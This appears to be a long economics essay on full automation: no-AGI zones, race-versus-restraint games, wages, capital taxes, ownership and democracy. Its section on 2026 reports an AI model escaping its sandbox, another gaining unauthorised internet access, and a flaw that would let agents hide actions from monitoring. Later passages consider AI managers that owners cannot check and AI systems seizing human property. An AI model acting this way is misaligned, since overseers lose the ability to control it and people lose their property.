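Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production needs finite resources besides compute and human skill, because the zone then has to compete with the AI economy for them. If the zone needs land, moving 1% of the workers there means moving 1% of the land too, and the AI economy loses the rent on that land as well as the wages. The proof then shows only that wages and rents together can't fall, but wages alone can.

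In a hypothetical village, each farmer works one hectare, grows ten sacks of grain a year and needs five to live on. AI companies start bidding for the land to use it for solar panels and data centres.

| Rent per hectare | Left for a tenant who farms | Left for an owner who farms | Income of an owner who leases the land out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sacks | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 6 sacks | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 12 sacks | −2 | 10 | 12 |

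At a rent of six sacks the tenants have to leave, even though the soil is as good and they work as hard as before. The owners can go on farming whatever the rent is, or lease out their land and live better than they did. This doesn't help the tenants, but people together still gain because they own the land as well as their labour, as Restrepo points out in a footnote.

Even owners aren't entirely safe. If the government taxes land at a fifth of its rental value and that value reaches 60 sacks, an owner whose farm grows 10 sacks owes 12 in tax.

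The village could protect itself by banning every use of its land except farming and housing. AI companies would then have no reason to bid, and rents would stay near what farmers can pay. The villagers would give up the twelve sacks a hectare that the companies were offering, so some would probably want to repeal the ban. Similarly, a zone can keep its electricity cheap if it owns its dams and forbids exports, but if it buys on an open market it has to pay whatever data centres will pay.

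The Amish, who limit their use of modern technology for religious reasons, are the closest real example of a no-AGI zone. They have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 today, inside the world's largest economy. But they mostly buy land at market prices, and in many settlements it is now so expensive that most men work in carpentry, construction or small factories instead of farming. These jobs exist because richer neighbours buy the men's work. The Amish also depend on American courts and soldiers, and on exemptions that Congress and the Supreme Court granted them.

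### Losing investment and skilled people

A zone that kept its land could still lose its machines if investors could earn more elsewhere. Suppose they used to earn 10% a year in the zone and can now earn 30% in the AI economy. They will withdraw capital until what remains in the zone also earns 30%. With the production function from the report's first table and σ at 0.5, the zone keeps only 30% of its machines. Its output falls from 100 to 51 and its total wages from 60 to 16.

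That is a far larger loss than most rents would cause, but two things could reduce it. Governments can restrict how much capital leaves, as Britain did until 1979. And if robots made machines two-thirds cheaper, a machine would cost about as much per year as before, even though investors want a higher return. The zone could then maintain its stock of equipment by importing machines. A slower economy that had something to sell would therefore be much better off trading than isolated.

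Skilled people may be harder to keep, and a society that has to stop them leaving by force is not human-centred in any sense worth defending. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, many of them young and well trained, until the government built a wall to stop them.

A slower society would probably be most at risk of losing engineers and electricians during the transition, while the AI economy still pays them high wages. After full automation there would be little demand for their work there, and they would move only for things like better medicine or a share in the profits. The slower society could give them less reason to leave by importing the medicine.

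### Whether stronger neighbours would leave it alone

A stronger military power could also take the land by force. Binder, who treats physical output as a guide to military power, expects an automated economy to make far more shells, drones and other weapons than its rivals. Its arms factories would run without people, and its army would need fewer and fewer soldiers. A small country with automated industry could therefore have more firepower than a much more populous one without it. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as one that starts later.

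Better weapons could widen the gap. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the idea that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a thirty-year lead in technology, which might be enough for military dominance. Thirty years is about how long output takes to double at growth of a little over 2% a year. The comparison holds only if the extra GDP comes from better technology. An economy that doubled by building more of the same factories would have twice as many weapons, but not more advanced ones.

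Binder expects this to make restraint unstable. If one US state bans the robots, investors will build in a neighbouring state. If the United States gives them up and China doesn't, China will soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology. The temptation to use it would never fade, and he thinks someone would give in.

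But a slower-growing society can survive beside a stronger neighbour if attacking it would do the attacker more harm than good.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of how a small economy can deter a much larger one. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's, yet the United States is very reluctant to attack it. This protection could weaken as the gap in output grows. Suppose a country has 200 missiles and each interceptor has an even chance of stopping one. On average, 100 missiles get through if the defender fires one interceptor at each, and 25 get through if it fires three. With ten, usually none do. A rival of similar size might not be able to afford 2,000 interceptors, but a rival a hundred times larger could. This calculation overstates how well the defence would work, because interceptors often fail together for the same reason and missiles aren't the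 only way to deliver a bomb.

Alliances can work without such weapons. Iceland has no army, and in the 1970s its economy was less than a hundredth the size of Britain's. It still won a long dispute with Britain over fishing grounds, partly by threatening to close an American base that NATO needed. So a small country can keep a valuable resource that a richer one wants. But Iceland could bargain with its location, and a slower society would need something that an AI-driven ally couldn't easily replace.

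A fast-growing AI economy would gain little by seizing a slower society's land. If that society held 1% of the world's useful land, and taking it raised the AI economy's output by 1%, the gain would equal about two weeks of growth at 30% a year. But once the AI economy had reached the limits of its resources and stopped growing, it could no longer get the same gain by waiting, and taking the land would raise its output by 1% permanently.

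A society could also automate its defences and heavy industry but reserve other work for people. In Binder's forecast, industry can double every year or two without machines replacing doctors, lawyers or babysitters, so this would be easier than it sounds. The country would depend on machines for its safety, but much of its daily work would remain human-centred.

### Restraint as a game

In Binder's account, each country will be tempted to abandon restraint. Whether it will be depends on what it expects to happen if it races ahead. Suppose two countries each choose between racing to automate and holding back. If both hold back, each gets 100. If one races alone, it gets 200 and the other gets 40. If both race, their rivalry leaves each with 80. If either country races, there is also some risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The table gives one country's average result.

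| What the two countries do | 10% risk of catastrophe | 60% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| It races, the other holds back | 180 | 80 |
| Both hold back | 100 | 100 |
| Both race | 72 | 32 |
| It holds back, the other races | 36 | 16 |

At a 10% risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 72, although each would get 100 if both held back.

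At a 60% risk of catastrophe, the race becomes a coordination problem. A country does best by holding back if it expects the other to do so, and it races only if it fears the other will. With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that the other will too. The change to a coordination problem happens at a 50% risk, where racing alone is worth exactly as much as joint restraint. It would also happen without any risk of catastrophe if people valued a slower way of life more than the gains from winning.

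Verification helps in both cases, but under different conditions. In the coordination problem, each country only needs reassurance that the other is holding back, so letting inspectors in may be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that knows its rival is holding back has even more reason to race, so inspections help only if they catch cheating early enough for the other side to respond. If a country caught cheating ends up in an ordinary race, worth 72, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time reaches 74%. Fast growth makes timely detection harder, because inspectors who take two years to notice a factory that doubles its output annually will find it producing four times as much.

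Countries may also disagree about the risk, and therefore about which game they are in. If one government puts the risk at 60% and the other at 10%, the optimistic one races regardless of what the inspectors report, and the cautious one then races too.

Binder's worry grows with the number of countries. If each of twenty countries has an independent 5% chance of breaking an agreement in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 64%. But a country with 1% of world output that broke away and doubled its economy every year would still take almost seven years to match the rest of the world combined, even if the others didn't grow. The other countries could use that time to cut off its supply of chips and machinery, or to give up their own restraint. The agreement is much more fragile if the country that breaks it is already as large as the United States or China.

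### Technologies that people slowed or refused

Such agreements have a better record than Binder's argument implies, though few of them required giving up much. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, and they have eliminated nearly all of them. Cheap substitutes were being developed, rich countries paid poorer ones to switch, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The trade restrictions made staying out less rewarding, which is one way to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem.

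The 1972 convention that banned biological weapons had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it, then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Its leaders apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons have partly succeeded. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Inspections helped, and so did American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own. North Korea still got its bomb after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and apart from South Africa, no country that built its own weapons has given them up. A similar result for AI would be that a few powers automated their economies and persuaded most others not to, which is not what defenders of a human-centred economy want.

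In other cases, societies gave up little by restraining a technology. The US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971, but the aircraft would probably have lost money. Biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules within about two years. A Chinese court imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui after he announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of two babies, and countries that banned the practice were not falling behind others. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while France kept its own. Germans lost a source of low-carbon electricity, but they could buy power from their neighbours and remained rich.

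Japan's long isolation eventually left it militarily weaker than the Western powers. From the 1630s its rulers allowed very little foreign trade, and during two centuries of peace its gunmakers fell far behind Europe's. Japan stayed independent because no country strong enough to force it to open to trade wanted to do so. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steam-powered warships, and Japan signed a treaty the following year.

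None of these precedents involves major powers jointly refusing a technology that could multiply their output. The closest is nuclear weapons, which also offered a great advantage, and the leading powers kept theirs. Both the ozone treaty and the limited spread of nuclear weapons suggest that agreements can last when members can detect and penalise cheating.

### The pauses and agreements of 2026

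AI companies faced a small version of this choice in 2026. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The prisoner's dilemma predicts this, because a company that stops alone loses ground without making the others stop.

OpenAI then paused on its own. In August it halted some frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September it stopped training its most capable models because another model had gained limited internet access. That month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. So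 a company can slow down on its own despite competition, at least just after a frightening accident.

These pauses were short. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Later that month the evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed vulnerabilities in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. A rival deciding whether to trust a pause would know even less than these invited evaluators.

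Several companies have also asked for joint restraint. In July, senior employees of leading AI labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies under antitrust law, as Huamani recounts in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs object only to rivals agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down by itself.

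The lawsuit raises a real difficulty because antitrust law exists partly to keep companies in a prisoner's dilemma. Customers gain when rivals can't agree to produce less. Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company wouldn't wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety testing lawful but thinks an agreement to slow innovation would be much harder to defend (The Legal 500, 2026, *Demandados por querer ir más despacio*). The court had not ruled by mid-November.

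On 29 September the White House signed a one-page accord with six companies instead of offering a waiver. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and review by a committee of each company's board. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The accord also doesn't limit the pace of development. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Audits could eventually become a form of verification, but these go to each company's own board, so competitors can't learn from them whether it is safe to slow down.

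Anthropic has since gone further than its February policy required. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no accident prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic accepted the delay even though it had sold shares to the public only eleven days earlier. Six weeks is a small sacrifice, however. In an economy that doubled every year, it would leave a country about 8% behind, compared with 75% for a two-year delay.

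Amodei also asked Congress for a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies trapped in a race they want to leave would ask for binding rules like these, but so would large companies that wanted to burden smaller ones. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, interprets Amodei's plan in the second way. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports both views and notes that Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal. The delays themselves are better evidence of the companies' motives than their statements, because companies give something up when they delay.

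The United States and China have made less progress, although a lasting agreement would need both. Through a new dialogue, they aim to share methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed in November that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. Neither step would limit how much of the economy machines may run, and Trump has said that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

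## What people would earn and own

If no such restraint holds and machines take over most work, people's living standards will depend on returns on what they own and payments from the government, as well as on wages. The level of wages (what people's work can buy), the labour share (the fraction of all income that goes to workers) and people's total income can each rise while another falls.

In a hypothetical country, the poorer half of the population earns 30% of all wages and owns 2% of the capital. Its output is 100 today and later rises to 1,000.

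| | Today | Output 1,000, labour share 15% | Output 1,000, labour share 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wages | 60 | 150 | 30 |
| Poorer half's wages | 18 | 45 | 9 |
| Poorer half's returns on capital | 0.8 | 17 | 19.4 |
| Poorer half's total income | 18.8 | 62 | 28.4 |
| Poorer half's share of national income | 19% | 6% | 3% |

In the middle column, the labour share falls by three-quarters, but wages rise two and a half times. In the last column, wages halve, yet the poorer half's income rises by 50% because the 2% of the country's capital they own now pays them more than their jobs used to. That rise is an average, and someone who owns no capital loses half her income.

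Total wages fall only if the labour share shrinks enough to outweigh the growth in output. If output rises by half, for example, the labour share has to drop from 60% to below 40% before workers as a group earn less. The think tank ITIF (2026) considers a lasting fall in labour income highly unlikely, because displaced workers have moved into new occupations after every earlier wave of automation. It advises governments not to change the tax base. This advice is reasonable as long as there are new occupations that machines can't also fill.

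### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often answer fears about wages with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which says that everyone gains if each producer does the work for which it gives up least. Suppose an AI system can draft 100 contracts or give 20 lessons in an hour, and a teacher can draft one contract or give one lesson. The AI system is better at both, but it gives up five contracts for each lesson, while the teacher gives up only one. If machine time is scarce, the economy produces more when the teacher gives lessons and the AI system drafts contracts.

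But she can charge no more than a machine lesson costs. A lesson takes the AI system three minutes, so she can earn up to $10 an hour if machine time rents for $200 an hour, but at most 10 cents if it rents for $2. She has a comparative advantage in teaching at either price, which determines the job she does, but her pay depends on the price of machine time.

At a wage of 10 cents an hour, a teacher may have no job, because her classroom costs more than that. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Paul Crowley, who says nobody would employ him if a model did all his work better, faster and for less than the cost of his food. Ricardo's two countries could also feed themselves without trading, so trade could only make them better off, but a worker who owns no land can't fall back on growing her own food.

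### High wages, or wages below subsistence

The economist Noah Smith argued in 2024 that wages could stay high even if AI became better than people at everything. He reasoned that computing power will always be limited, so its owners will save it for the most valuable uses and leave other work to people. Restrepo's "no-AGI zone" supports a similar conclusion for workers as a group. Those who predict very low wages expect instead that firms will keep building machines until machine work costs almost nothing.

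Cheap machines needn't make workers poor, because they also make goods cheaper. Suppose someone works eight hours a day and is paid what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. Producing her food, housing and energy for a day takes two hours of machine work, and may also require land and fuel.

| Machine work, per hour | Her daily wage | Days of necessities it buys if land and fuel are free | If they cost $5 per day of necessities |
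|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $80 | 4 | 3.2 |
| $1 | $8 | 4 | 1.1 |
| $0.10 | $0.80 | 4 | 0.15 |

If land and fuel are free, a worker's wage and her cost of living fall together, so she loses nothing. If better machines then needed only one hour instead of two to produce the same necessities, her living standard would double. But if the prices of land and fuel stay the same, she can no longer support herself once machine work costs 10 cents an hour.

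The two sides disagree about what will be scarce. Wages stay high if machines are scarcer than the land and energy people live on. Wages can fall below subsistence if machines are easy to multiply and compete with people for land and energy, as tractors competed with horses for farmland.

A rough calculation shows how strong that competition could be. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels on that much land would supply around 10 kilowatts on average, enough to run about ten H100 chips and their cooling. If replacing a worker takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, the low end of Restrepo's range, each chip could do one office worker's thinking around the clock. At the top of his range, replacing one worker would take a thousand chips, and using the land to feed a person would be much more productive.

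A wage below subsistence would not mean that people as a whole were poor, but their incomes would depend mostly on what they owned. In the village where AI companies bid for farmland, the tenants lost their living, while the owners could lease out their land for more than they had ever earned.

### Why ownership is so much more unequal than income

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel put the US figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

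If every American's wealth were in the same index fund, full automation would raise the income Gini to about 0.75, compared with the highest recorded in any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. But the poor mostly own different things from the rich. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. A cheap house doesn't help produce computers, robots or energy, and most of its value is not in land that a robot factory might want. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

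Automation is likely to raise the value of companies much more than the value of houses. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares that US households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Young AI companies often have even fewer owners, since most people can't buy shares in them.

This is a good argument that homeowners' share of wealth would fall, but it understates the value of a house to the person living in it. A family that owns its home doesn't have to outbid anyone for somewhere to live, so it is protected from rising rents even if the house is a poor investment, as long as property taxes don't rise too.

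Full automation would also remove the usual way young people come to own capital. Today they save part of their wages for retirement, and their savings pay for equipment that raises the next generation's wages. If wages were a small part of income, children would own roughly what their parents gave them. Longer lives would delay inheritance, so people might wait decades to receive that wealth, until late in their own lives.

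### Taxing capital that can leave

Trammell and Patel recommend a progressive tax on capital in every country. They think this tax would be easier to justify than today's taxes, because the government would no longer need to reward hard work. But it would be harder to collect, because capital can move between countries and would soon move faster.

In one example, an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One raises its taxes, so she puts all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year and she reinvests everything, the low-tax country has twice as much of her capital as the high-tax country after about eight years. If capital earns 100%, this takes about seven months. Factories without workers could also go almost anywhere, including places with few people. If one tax haven attracted enough capital to outgrow everyone else, other countries could no longer threaten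 it with sanctions, as the United States did when it pressed Switzerland to give up banking secrecy.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) disputes both the prediction and the remedy. He argues that the labour share can approach zero only in extreme cases, where machines are perfect substitutes for people or capital keeps earning enough to justify further investment forever. If hardware loses 30% of its value each year because better models appear, and savers want another 3%, a machine has to earn 33% a year before anyone builds more. On Binder's estimates, returns would be that high for the first few doublings of output. Nobody can show that they would stay that high forever, so Albrecht is right that the labour share might settle at 20% or 30%.

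Albrecht is less convincing on perfect substitutes, which he calls a knife-edge case. In Restrepo's model, perfect substitution arises once compute can do all the bottleneck work. Labour isn't worthless then, contrary to Albrecht's claim, because a worker can still earn what it would cost to replace her with compute.

His objection to the tax is stronger. If savers insist on 5% a year after tax and the government takes half of all capital income, machines have to earn 10% before tax, so investors let the stock shrink until the remaining machines are scarce enough to earn that much. If σ is one, workers initially receive 60 out of an output of 100, and depreciation is ignored, the capital stock falls by 68% and total wages fall to 38. The tax raises only 13, so workers would be worse off even if they received all of it. A worldwide tax wouldn't avoid this, because savers who can't move their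 money can still spend more of it.

Albrecht also claims that workers lose more when machines can replace them easily, but that doesn't follow. If σ is two in the same example, the capital stock falls further, by 86%, but wages fall only to 45 because workers depend less on the machines.

The tax's damage to wages matters most during the transition. Once wages are a tiny part of income, reducing them has little effect on total income, and government payments matter far more. The tax's main harm is then slower growth, because growth depends on reinvestment.

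### Taxes on consumption, profits and land

A tax on consumption avoids that cost if its rate never changes, because people can't escape it by spending sooner. In the table, capital earns 30% a year, and a few owners use the Ramsey rule to choose how much to reinvest, with η at 2 and ρ at 2%. The government gives the revenue to people who own nothing, and they spend it.

| | Growth rate | Owners consume | Owners reinvest | Others receive | Others' income after 20 years (starts at 100) |
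|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 14% | 53% | 47% | 0% | 0 |
| 20% tax on capital income | 11% | 43% | 37% | 20% | 900 |
| Consumption tax raising the same at first | 14% | 33% | 47% | 20% | 1,640 |

After twenty years, people without capital are much better off under the consumption tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) also expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue as labour's share falls, because the most that labour taxes can raise shrinks towards zero as a share of output.

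But a consumption tax collects little from owners who spend very little of their wealth. Someone with $1 trillion who spends $100 million a year would pay about $38 million under the tax in the table, compared with $60 billion under the capital tax. If such people came to own nearly everything, the consumption tax would raise almost nothing. Trammell and Patel also object that the rich could wait to spend until a government lowered the rate, and that ownership would stay concentrated.

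Brookings' *The Future of Tax Policy* considers a still harder case, in which AI systems run AI companies and reinvest most of the surplus. These companies would report little taxable profit, pay few wages and support little human consumption. The government would then have to tax the accumulation of data centres and power plants directly, and accept slower growth.

Some capital income is easier to tax. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the return an investor needs to make an investment worthwhile from any return above it, which economists call rent. If investors would have built an AI company for a 10% return and it earns 40% because it has no competitors, a government could tax the extra 30 percentage points without discouraging the investment. This would partly answer Albrecht, although it is hard to know what return an investor would have accepted for a risky project.

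Land and minerals can't move abroad or shrink in response to a tax. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at no more than about 5% of income, so taxing them couldn't stop inequality from growing. The tax could still prevent poverty, because 5% of income in an economy ten times today's size would equal half of today's total output.

### Public funds and shared ownership

Governments could also give people capital instead of taxing it. Suppose a public fund owns 10% of the capital in the untaxed economy above. The fund earns a 30% return but has to grow 14% a year to keep its share, so it can pay out 16% of its assets each year, or about 5% of national income. If the economy were ten times its present size, these payments would nearly match everything workers earn today. Paying out the whole return would almost double the payments at first, but the fund would stop growing and its share would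 halve every five years.

Norway's oil fund is the largest existing example, with about $2 trillion for 5.6 million people. L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) describes the best likely future as a richer and more unequal Norway, in which everyone lives well but almost nobody can rise through their own work. Public funds also depend on whoever controls the government. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the yearly dividend from the state's oil fund by about half to help close a budget gap.

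Individual shares are harder for a government to take back, but people can sell them. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s. Many sold them cheaply, and a small group of businessmen soon controlled much of the country's industry. A rule against selling, like the one on the hypothetical island at the start, prevents this. Web Directions' *What remains scarce after AGI?* describes universal basic capital as giving citizens an ownership share in capital assets. Anyone designing such a scheme would have to choose between the risk that a government takes the assets back and the risk that people sell them.

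The United States has made a small start by depositing $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 7% a year, the account would hold about $3,400 when the child turned eighteen. At 30%, it would hold about $112,000, but everyone else's investments would have grown just as fast.

Sam Altman has suggested giving everyone a share of computing power, which they could use, sell or donate. If each person received a fixed amount, enough to replace one worker, it would earn them at least as much as a job would in Restrepo's economy, because their wage there can't exceed the cost of that compute. But if the world's compute doubled every year, their portion of it would shrink about a thousandfold in ten years. A fixed percentage would grow with the total, although someone would have to pay for the new chips.

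None of these schemes would have to take much from the rich to end material poverty. L Rudolf L calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled sixteen times, 1% of it would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. Mowshowitz thinks inequality beyond that point matters little in itself. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and a much longer life while other people owned galaxies. But he agrees that great wealth can become political power. Even if the economy could afford a small transfer, voters might not be able to insist on it.

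### What happened to Britain's landowners

In an automated economy, people might live as landowners once did, on rent from an asset that others put to work. In the 1870s, fewer than 7,000 people still owned about four-fifths of Britain's land. But farming's share of national income fell from about a third in 1801 to 6% in 1901, and cheap American grain pushed down farm rents from the late 1870s. In 1846 Parliament repealed the tariffs that protected British grain, and in 1911 it took away the House of Lords' power to veto most laws.

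British landowners' influence declined faster than their living standards. Some grew even richer, especially those who owned coalfields or parts of London. The decline took more than a century, during which British output doubled about three times. An economy that doubled every year would grow that much in about three years.

Beren Millidge, in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, expects human owners of capital to lose their position as the landed aristocracy did. Landowners understood farms, but most of the growth came from factories and railways, often in companies that reinvested their own profits and didn't need a landowner's money. Investors today can't buy a fund that includes every promising start-up either. If AI systems found and built the next kinds of capital, some of the gains would go to them. Millidge argues that losing even 1% in each round of growth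 would eventually leave the original owners with almost nothing. That is true, but the speed depends heavily on the percentage, since the owners would take 69 rounds to lose half at 1% and only seven at 10%.

L Rudolf L reaches the opposite conclusion about money. He argues that talent is currently surprisingly hard to buy. By his account, Jeff Bezos's space company Blue Origin started before SpaceX and was better funded for most of its history, yet SpaceX has dominated it. A commenter disputes the funding comparison. If AI systems replace talented people, anyone with enough money can rent as many copies of the best system as they like. Newcomers could then no longer beat the rich by being cleverer, which is how industrialists beat landowners.

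The two accounts can't both be right about who plays the industrialist. If AI systems work only for whoever pays them, owners gain loyal industrialists and capital matters more than ever. But if AI systems can keep some of what they earn and pursue their own aims, they are the new industrialists and people are the landowners. A commenter on Millidge's essay argues that aristocrats would have kept their position if their workers and industrialists had all been devoted to enriching them.

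People could also end up owning companies in name only, even if AI systems owned no shares. Millidge notes that managers already know far more about a company than its investors do, and expects the gap to widen greatly when the managers are AI systems. Shareholders in large companies have had little say in daily decisions for about a century but have still received dividends. However, they had auditors, courts and rival bidders who could understand what managers were doing. Owners who couldn't check their AI managers would have to accept whatever payments the managers chose to make.

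### Whether property rights would last

All of this assumes that the law will keep recognising people's property. Mowshowitz lists this among several doubtful assumptions in Trammell and Patel's essay, including that people will still own most capital and control their own future. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea.

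On the podcast AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi proposes letting AI systems own property. He argues that they would then protect everyone's property, even if people did no useful work, because taking it from people could damage the capital markets that AI owners relied on. Peter Salib, in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), also thinks that rights to hold property and make contracts would make AI systems less likely to attack people, but in his version AI systems would still want to trade for human labour.

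Assadi's argument works only if AI systems that own property couldn't take people's property without making their own less secure. But rulers have often taken property from only one group of owners. Between 1536 and 1541, Henry VIII took the lands of England's monasteries, which held perhaps a quarter of the country's farmland. He sold much of this land to other landowners, whose own titles remained secure. AI systems could similarly single out human owners, though this would be harder if people and AI systems held shares in the same companies through the same funds.

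People could also lose their property without anyone breaking the law. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* gives the hypothetical example of nobles who make the law so complex that they can dispossess other nobles by due process. Something close to this happened to Native Americans. In 1887 Congress began dividing tribal land into private plots and selling what it called the surplus. Many of the new owners then lost their plots because they had little choice but to sell or couldn't pay the taxes. By 1934 Native American land had shrunk from 138 million acres to 48 million. Most of the people who lost it had not been citizens in 1887 and could not vote for the Congress that changed the rules.

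## How people's political power would change

Whether people keep their property, or receive a share of what machines produce, depends on who makes the laws. For most of history ordinary people had no part in making them. One explanation for the change is that rulers came to need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Tilly's account of war and taxation supports this. Full automation could end rulers' need for people in all three roles.

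Governments' dependence on their people is easiest to measure in taxes. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment supplied about 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024, and 46% in Britain. A government that raises money this way loses revenue whenever its people emigrate, fall ill or stop working, while one that relied on taxes from data centres would lose much less.

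### The vote as a promise

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that a rich elite gave the vote to people who would then tax it because it feared revolution and couldn't make a believable promise to share its wealth without giving up power.

Invented numbers make their model easier to follow. A country has 80 poor people who earn 50 a year each and 20 rich people who earn 300 each. The government can tax at most 40% of income, because people would hide their work from a higher tax, and it divides the revenue equally among everyone. If the poor revolt, they win and share what is left of the economy, but the fighting permanently destroys half of it. They can revolt only in certain years, such as during a slump. The table shows what a poor person can expect on average, starting from a year when revolt is possible, if she values next year's income at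 90% of this year's.

| What the rich offer, or the poor do | Average yearly income of a poor person |
|---|---|
| No payments | 50 |
| Payments only when revolt is possible, one year in ten | 54 |
| Revolution | 62.5 |
| Payments only when revolt is possible, eight years in ten | 66 |
| The vote | 70 |

If the poor can rarely revolt, they reject temporary payments because they know the payments will stop once the threat of revolt passes. Getting the vote satisfies them because a poor majority can then set taxes every year. If the poor can revolt in most years, the rich have to keep paying, so the poor accept the payments and the rich keep power.

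A well-organised working class may be less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this idea to explain Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party in the late nineteenth century. Germany's rulers created a welfare state but kept real power until 1919. Germans received public money decades before they could choose their government, so a basic income would not by itself show that people still have power.

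The British record fits the model fairly well. When Earl Grey introduced electoral reform in 1831, he told Parliament that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The reform of 1867, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, came a year after riots in Hyde Park.

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. But Grey feared large, angry crowds, and gun ownership is a poor measure of that threat. Some countries extended the vote peacefully, which is a stronger objection. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?*, argue that much of the elite gained from a larger electorate, because politicians then had to compete by providing public services instead of handing out favours. Britain's growing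 towns badly needed sewers and clean water. This motive could survive automation, but only where the rich still depended on the same services as everyone else.

Automation might end the rich's fear of revolt. If automated police made revolution so destructive that only 30% of the economy was left, each poor person in the example would end up with 37.5, less than the 50 she already had. The rich could then safely offer the poor nothing. If machines also took her job, revolution would become tempting again, but by then a robot army might make revolution hopeless.

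### Soldiers and votes

Von Knebel finds it more plausible that elites feared foreign armies. The elites needed huge numbers of soldiers, and extending political rights made recruiting them easier. He cites Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni, who treat the vote as another believable promise, because soldiers who could vote after the war could make sure the government rewarded them. Many European countries introduced universal suffrage around major wars. Britain's 1918 reform gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to servicemen from the age of 19.

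Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2014) argue that railways made mass armies possible by letting states move and supply millions of men, and that accurate long-range weapons later made such armies less useful.

Military service didn't always bring the vote. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but southern states kept most of their Black residents from voting until the 1960s. The Soviet Union had one of the largest armies in history and no free elections. Some groups also won the vote without serving as soldiers, as New Zealand's women did in 1893.

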